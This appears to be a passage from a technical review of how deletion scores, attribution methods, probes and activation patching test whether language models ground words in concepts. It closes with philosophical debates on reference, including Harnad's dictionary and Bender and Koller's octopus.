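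Methods that only weight tokens are less exposed to this problem. Jiang and colleagues compute the weights from a frozen copy of the model and treat them as constants during each update, so training doesn't reward the model for changing its behaviour on masked pictures. Ye and colleagues rescale the weights so that a response's total weight stays the same however much it depends on the picture. The weights can still be wrong if a token's apparent dependence on the picture comes from fragility the model already had.

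Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, tested for such tokens. They measured each token's divergence twice, once after blacking out parts of the picture (S) and once after adding noise too slight to change what the picture shows (S′). Many tokens reacted strongly to both, and they call these "brittle anchors". Their method scores each token by

S · max(0, 1 − S′ / (S + η))

where η is a small constant. If S is 1, a token keeps about 0.9 of its score when S′ is 0.1, but only about 0.1 when S′ is 0.9. Leaving out the noise check lowered the larger model's average accuracy from 62.5% to 61.2%. The difference is small, but it suggests that some of the measured dependence was not useful evidence from the picture. The check can't catch every kind of fragility, since a token may be stable under slight noise and still react badly to black patches.

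Jiang and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether training itself causes fragility. They compared their method with GRPO and DAPO on three benchmarks, using the original pictures, masked pictures and pictures from other questions. Their model had the highest accuracy with the original pictures and the lowest with both kinds of altered picture. A model that uses pictures should have low accuracy with the wrong picture. But they acknowledge that a larger fall with masked pictures may only mean that the model has become more vulnerable to damage.

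They therefore had two language models check the descriptions written by each system for 100 questions from each benchmark. Both judges found that the researchers' model covered 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points more of the relevant facts than DAPO's, and that the share of its responses with visual errors was 3 to 14 points lower. This is better evidence of improved perception than any deletion effect, because it is based on what the model wrote about intact pictures, but it doesn't rule out that the model also became more fragile.

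Other studies give only indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues added pictures of pure noise to text-only questions, and PAPO was at least as accurate as the baseline. So the model had not learned to rely on pictures indiscriminately, but the test doesn't show how it behaves when half of a relevant picture is missing. Wang and colleagues also combined PAPO with NoisyRollout, a method that trains on responses to moderately distorted pictures. The smaller model averaged 49.9% with PAPO, 50.6% with NoisyRollout and 51.9% with both, so PAPO's benefit is at least compatible with training on distorted pictures. Ye and colleagues report that their model's dependence on pictures rose along with its accuracy during training. They interpret this as better perception, but greater fragility could have caused part of the rise.

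A more direct test would hide only patches irrelevant to the question. A model that had learned to use the evidence should keep its answer, while a fragile one would often change it.

Cho and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring perception without hiding anything. They ask the model simple questions about each training picture, such as what length is marked on a line, and use the answers to train the part of the network that processes images. The rest of the network learns from the final answers, as in GRPO. The method averaged 37.2 with the smaller model and 44.0 with the larger one, about two points above GRPO in both cases. It requires questions and correct answers for every training picture, which Cho and colleagues had another language model supply.

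## What deletion effects can and cannot show about grounding

Suppose that removing "youngest" from "Where is the youngest teacher from?" lowers a model's probability for the column age from 0.95 to 0.05. A cautious researcher would conclude that the prediction depends on the word, and a bold one that the model knows what "youngest" means. Two more claims lie between these, and each of the four needs different evidence:

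| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Dependence: the output depends on the word | The output changes when the word goes, under more than one replacement |
| Linking: the model relates the word to the concept | The output follows the word's meaning when someone swaps words or columns |
| Origin: pretraining supplied that relation | The model has the relation before it trains on the task, or applies it to concepts missing from the task's training data |
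| Meaning: the word refers to something for the model | A theory of reference, and facts about how the model's internal states relate to the world |

A deletion score measures how much a prediction depends on a word. The claims in the table get roughly stronger from top to bottom, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. A model may have linked "youngest" to age even if a given prediction didn't need the word, so a score near zero is only weak evidence against a link. A word could also come to refer to something through later training, in which case pretraining need not have supplied the relation.

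### Low scores for what the model already knows

A passage can get a low score because another passage repeats it, or because the model learned the same fact in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied the second cause by fine-tuning Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one collection of cybersecurity texts and holding back another. Each of their 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six passages, three from each collection. Fine-tuning taught the models much of the material. When they answered without any passages, it raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 42.2% to 76.6%, and of the Qwen model of the same size from 53.8% to 96.8%.

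The researchers then scored the passages with four attribution methods, on the original models and on the fine-tuned ones. Two of the methods were AttriBoT and ContextCite. TracLLM repeatedly halves the text and keeps the parts that matter most, and TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the response with those for the text. To measure how far a method's ranking changed with fine-tuning, they used rank-biased overlap:

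RBO = (1 − ρ) · Σ ρᵈ⁻¹ · A(d)

A(d) is the share of the top d passages that the two rankings have in common, and the sum runs over the depths d. The main results use ρ = 0.5, which gives the top passage half the weight. Identical rankings score 1. The four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on the model. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.32, so the lowest scores are barely above chance.

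Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank whether or not the model has also learned its content. That standard is fair for finding supporting evidence but wrong for measuring dependence, since a model that has learned a fact depends less on the passage that repeats it, and the passage's score should fall. A model fine-tuned on unrelated text would have been a useful baseline, because any fine-tuning may change the order of six passages of similar relevance.

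The researchers also tested whether the scores could separate passages the model had learned from passages that were new to it. None of the methods labels passages as learned or new, so they added rules for turning scores into labels. For AttriBoT, a passage counts as new if it has at least a sixth of the total positive score, and as learned otherwise. The labels were right about half the time, as random labels would be, and the best result was 0.52.

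The choice of questions may be part of the reason. The test used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages and the original model got wrong. The fine-tuned model needs none of the six passages to answer these, so removing a new passage may change as little as removing a learned one. The rule also can't distinguish a passage the model already knew from an irrelevant one, because both get low scores. Both problems affect any attempt to infer the source of an answer from deletion scores, and better tuning would not remove them. Trinh and colleagues point out that removing a passage leaves in place whatever the model has learned in its weights.

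The usual tests of attribution would not reveal this problem. They remove text and measure the change in the response's log-probability, so learned knowledge affects them the same way it affects the scores. They are also partly circular. One test measures how well the scores predict the effects of random removals, and ContextCite, which fits a formula to random removals, did best on it for every model and dataset in the study.

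Trinh and colleagues propose measuring whether the model still answers correctly when given only the top-ranked passages or only the rest. Their combined measure, which also includes the consistency of the rankings, ranked the methods differently from the likelihood-based tests. They take this as evidence that likelihood alone is insufficient. However, they computed the two kinds of measure on different datasets, which could explain some of the disagreement, so the comparison is less convincing than the argument about circularity.

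Finally, they warn against treating attribution scores as direct evidence in citation rewards such as SelfCite's. Suppose a model already knows a fact, and gives the statement a probability of 0.97 with only the right passage and 0.96 with everything except that passage. The reward for citing that passage is ln(0.97/0.96), or about 0.01. An irrelevant passage with the two probabilities reversed gets about −0.01. The gap is so small that chance could easily decide which citation scores higher, although a reader checking the fact still needs the right passage. Trinh and colleagues did not train a model on this reward, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

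Knowledge in a model's weights can also hide links between words and columns. Erasing-then-awakening found no link for "points" in "How many points did arnaud demare receive?". Arnaud Démare is a racing cyclist, and a model that learned this in pretraining might predict from his name alone that the question is about points. Erasing "points" would then have little effect.

### Words that predict a concept without referring to it

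High scores can also mislead. In the question about games at Braly stadium, erasing "at" lowered the classifier's confidence in the column Venue more than erasing "braly" did, probably because "at" often comes before the name of a place. "At" is a cue word, one that makes a concept more probable without referring to it. Its high score correctly reflects the output's dependence on the word, but it would be a mistake to conclude that "at" refers to Venue.

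Even a high score for the right word can come from a cue. Suppose that nearly every training question with a superlative such as "youngest" or "oldest" is about age. A model could then learn that any superlative indicates the age column. Here are invented probabilities for age in a table that has columns for both age and height:

| Question | Model that links "youngest" to age | Model that treats any superlative as a cue |
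|---|---|---|
| "Where is the youngest teacher from?" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Where is the teacher from?" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Where is the tallest teacher from?" | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The deletion score of "youngest" is 0.90 in both models. The models differ only on the last question, which requires replacing the word with another instead of deleting it.

Causal theories of meaning have long faced a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental symbol "X" that means dogs because dogs cause it. A blow to the head might also cause an "X", but nobody wants "X" to mean that. Such theories have to separate the causes that fix a symbol's content from those that only trigger it. Anyone who infers links from deletion scores has to make the same distinction among words. "Stadium" and "at" both raise the probability of Venue, and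 the size of the effect doesn't show which of them refers to it.

Training a linker on many questions removes some of these errors. "At" also comes before times and events, so its effect on Venue should vary between questions and partly average out. The effect of a cue that always accompanies a concept would remain, and if teachers appeared in the training data only in questions about age, training would strengthen a link between "teacher" and age. Liu and colleagues list an error that may have a related cause. Their system linked "matinee" to a column called Performance, perhaps because a matinee is a kind of performance, although the annotators had marked no such link.

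A further test is to replace the age column with one for year of birth. The model should then link "youngest" to year of birth and write a query that sorts in descending order. A model that had memorized "youngest" together with "age" and an ascending sort would fail. Pi and colleagues ran a milder version of this test by renaming columns, and the system still missed most of the column links.

A link is therefore a pattern over many changes. The prediction should change when the word's meaning changes, stay the same when a synonym replaces the word, and follow the concept when the column is renamed. A deletion score is one observation in that pattern, and it becomes good evidence of a link once substitutions have ruled out the obvious cues.

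### Did pretraining supply the links?

Liu and colleagues' training data make it hard to show that BERT already linked words to concepts before this training. The correct query names every concept that counts as mentioned, so the linker only has to learn which words go with concepts that someone has already identified. Reviewers of the paper worried that the concept classifier might "steal" supervision in this way.

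Liu and colleagues answer with the control that replaces BERT with a randomly initialized network. It did worse than string matching on SQUALL, which shows that the labels and the extra modules are not enough by themselves. The contrastive system, which had a pretrained BERT and the same labels but no erasing, also did worse than string matching there, so the good result needed both pretraining and erasing. Some of the links would also be hard to learn from a few thousand questions, such as the one between "registered" and a table called student_enrolment, which share no word.

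But a random network also makes a bad classifier, so the control may have failed because its training labels were poor. The linker learns from how much the classifier's confidence falls when a word is erased. If the classifier is poor at classifying the questions, erasing "youngest" may lower its confidence in age by 0.02 and erasing "the" by 0.03, and a linker trained on such numbers will fail. Pretraining could have helped simply by giving BERT a general ability to process language, which it used to learn the links from the queries.

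The boundary between these explanations is not sharp. If pretraining gives "youngest" and "age" similar vectors, one could call that a link already or merely a good starting point for learning one. Still, some experiments would separate the explanations better:

- Train a random network on the deletion scores from BERT's classifier. If it links well, the quality of the scores was what mattered.
- Keep BERT's learned word vectors and randomize only the layers above them. This would separate what BERT learned about single words from what its layers add.
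- Remove every question about age from the training data, then test whether the system links "youngest" to age. If it does, the link must come from pretraining or from a more general rule that the system learned on other columns.

The last of these seems the most informative. Spider already tests systems on databases they did not train on, but common columns such as age occur in many databases, so a system may still have learned about them from the training queries.

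### Control tasks

Liu and colleagues describe their problem as an instance of a more general one with probes. A probe might succeed because a network's internal vectors contain the property it is meant to detect, or because the probe itself has learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorizing.

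Their main example is identifying parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a list of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Since the tags have nothing to do with language, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

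selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from before BERT, a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, identified 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units identified 97.3% of the real tags but also 92.8% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered the accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points, so the large probe had far more capacity to memorize than the task required.

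Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two upper layers with an untrained network that sat on top of ELMo's learned word vectors:

| Vectors | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: accuracy | Hidden-layer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

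ELMo's second layer seems to add nothing to an untrained network if we compare only accuracy, but it is clearly better on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network do well by recognizing individual words. They think this is harder from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely on something ELMo learned about parts of speech.

Comparisons with an untrained network can therefore mislead in both directions. The untrained network performed so well in this experiment that pretraining looked unnecessary, and so badly in Liu and colleagues' experiment that pretraining looks like the whole explanation, even though the failure has several possible causes.

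A control task for linking could replace each column name with a random one, using the same replacement in every database. For example, the column of ages would always be called "venue". A system that memorizes which words go with which column names would learn to link "youngest" to "venue" nearly as well as to "age". If pretraining supplied the link, the system should do much worse with the random names. The system's selectivity would be the difference between its F1 with the real names and its F1 with the random ones.

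Selectivity can mislead, although *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents it as the way to interpret a probe's accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. This probe learned 74.48% of the random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on random labels may not come from the probe alone. A probe that learned the control task by itself should be able to do so from any vectors, including those of an untrained network. The control task and the untrained network are therefore best used together.

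The control also has to test for the available shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies internal states from a model's written reasoning into another run and trains probes to predict which states will let the model recover. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state comes. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat it, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Position could also be a shortcut in linking, because "where" and "who" usually come first in a question.

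### Changing the model from inside

A probe that passes its controls shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests use by removing a property from the internal vectors and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. One way is to train a linear classifier to detect the property, remove the direction in the vectors that the classifier relies on, and repeat until no linear classifier can detect it. Removing only the information about age would damage a sentence less than deleting "youngest", which removes everything the word contributes, including its grammar. It is sensible to compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions, to check that any change in behaviour doesn't come from general damage to the vectors.

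Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, build a general theory around this operation, which they call an interchange intervention. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of what the network might be doing. For the teacher question, the model could say that the adjective determines two variables, the column C and the direction D, and that the query sorts by C in direction D:

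| Adjective | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| youngest | age | ascending |
| oldest | age | descending |
| tallest | height | descending |

The researcher then proposes where the network stores each variable, for example that certain directions in the adjective's vector hold C. To test this, the researcher runs the network on the "tallest" question, copies the values in those directions, and inserts them into a run on the "youngest" question. If the proposal is right, the network should now sort by height in ascending order and find the shortest teacher. Neither question asked for the shortest teacher, so this result would be strong evidence, which no deletion could provide, that the network represents the column separately from the sort order.

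The share of such swaps that produce the predicted output measures how well the causal model fits. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), research on large models in practice aims only for an approximate fit. Geiger and colleagues also include behavioural methods in their framework, describing an explanation method such as LIME as a causal model with two variables, the input and the output. Deletion scores fit the same description. Patching adds at least one variable between them, and the claim that a model relates "youngest" to age is about such a variable.

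To support the claim about origin, the researcher would have to find the variable in the pretrained model before any training on queries. If the variable appears only after that training, the training probably created it. If the researcher has to train something to locate the variable, the worry about probes applies again, and the search needs its own controls.

Interventions inside a network can also understate a component's importance, because other components may compensate. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copied the name "Mary" to the output. When they disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed little before took over much of the copying. Judged by the output alone, the disabled heads would have looked much less important than they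 were. Similarly, deleting "age" from a question may have little effect if "youngest" remains.

Patching can fail for a similar reason. By the later layers, information from "youngest" may have spread to the vector for "teacher", so replacing the vector for "youngest" in those layers might change nothing, even though replacing it in an earlier layer would have changed the query.

Unlike deleting words, intervening on a model's internal components can stop the backup from reacting. The researcher records every component's values in a normal run, then disables one component while holding the others at their recorded values. This measures the disabled component's direct contribution. It could also settle, as deletions cannot, whether a model uses "age" and "youngest" together or uses "youngest" only when "age" is missing. However, holding components fixed can produce combinations of values that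 never occur in a normal run, so the network may again behave strangely because its state is strange.

### Harnad's dictionary and the octopus

Even a perfect account of how a model internally links "youngest" to age would describe only how the model connects expressions. Whether those expressions refer to anything is an older question. Harnad illustrated it in 1990 with a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that Harnad was criticizing classical AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols, and that he thought the problem could be solved. He proposed connecting the symbols to sensory representations, some preserving the shapes of things and others picking out the features that distinguish one category from another.

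Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one speaker while pretending to be the other. Bender and Koller expected the octopus, which has never encountered a coconut, to fail when asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. They conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language can't recover its meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.

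Language models now answer such requests plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023. The argument therefore has to rest on the intuition that the octopus would not understand its replies even if they were perfect.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is wrong about some language models. They agree that connections among words are not enough, because many different networks of words could each be consistent, and something has to connect one of them to our world. They raise the same objection to Harnad's solution, since it connects symbols to sensory representations without explaining what makes those representations about anything. In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière state two conditions for reference:

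- An internal state carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

The selection condition is meant to allow for misrepresentation, which is possible when a state has the function of carrying information and can fail at it. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because smoke doesn't have that function.

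They argue that text can provide the causal chain, using enriched uranium as an example. Most people have never encountered it, but they can still talk about it because they learned the word from others, who may also have learned it from others. A model that learns from human text is a further link in that chain. Their main example of selection is fine-tuning a model to give factually accurate answers. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world, so this training favours internal states that carry information about the world.

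Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models that learn only to predict text. In a 2026 post, they present a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game as the most plausible case for grounding. Such models develop internal states that track the positions on the board, and these states causally affect the moves the models output.

The argument is still contested. In a comment on that post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes don't change this. His objection only partly applies, because Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly make no claim about understanding. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asks why the internal states of a simple control device, which people also tune until it behaves successfully, would not meet the same conditions. This objection is stronger, because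 accepting it would make reference very common and much less interesting.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that connection to the world is the only notion of grounding relevant here but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) seeks a solution in how reference relates to the connections among words. It holds that if a model's states do refer, they do so because people's use of words to refer has left traces in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations.

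### Whether deletion results bear on reference

Deletion results can't decide between these positions. Bender and Koller's argument already grants that the octopus responds to the words in great detail, so they would expect its reply to change if someone removed "coconut" from a telegraph message. Two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs have the same deletion scores, even if the words refer to something for only one of them.

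Deletion results do have a smaller role in Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, which requires a system to use the information that its states carry. Internal interventions can test this directly, and deletions can help by identifying which words to trace through the network. Neither kind of experiment establishes what a state carries information about, or why training favoured that state. Those questions require evidence about the training data and the training objective.

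The training objective of erasing-then-awakening counts against the strongest reading of "grounding". If someone changed the age of every teacher in the table, the correct query for the youngest teacher's hometown would stay the same, and so would the labels the system learned from. Training on these labels therefore rewards the system for connecting one expression with another, but not for tracking anyone's actual age.

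If BERT's "youngest" is about youth at all, that must come from pretraining. BERT was pretrained to predict text, and no later stage rewarded true answers, so by Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account, it is one of the less certain cases of grounding.
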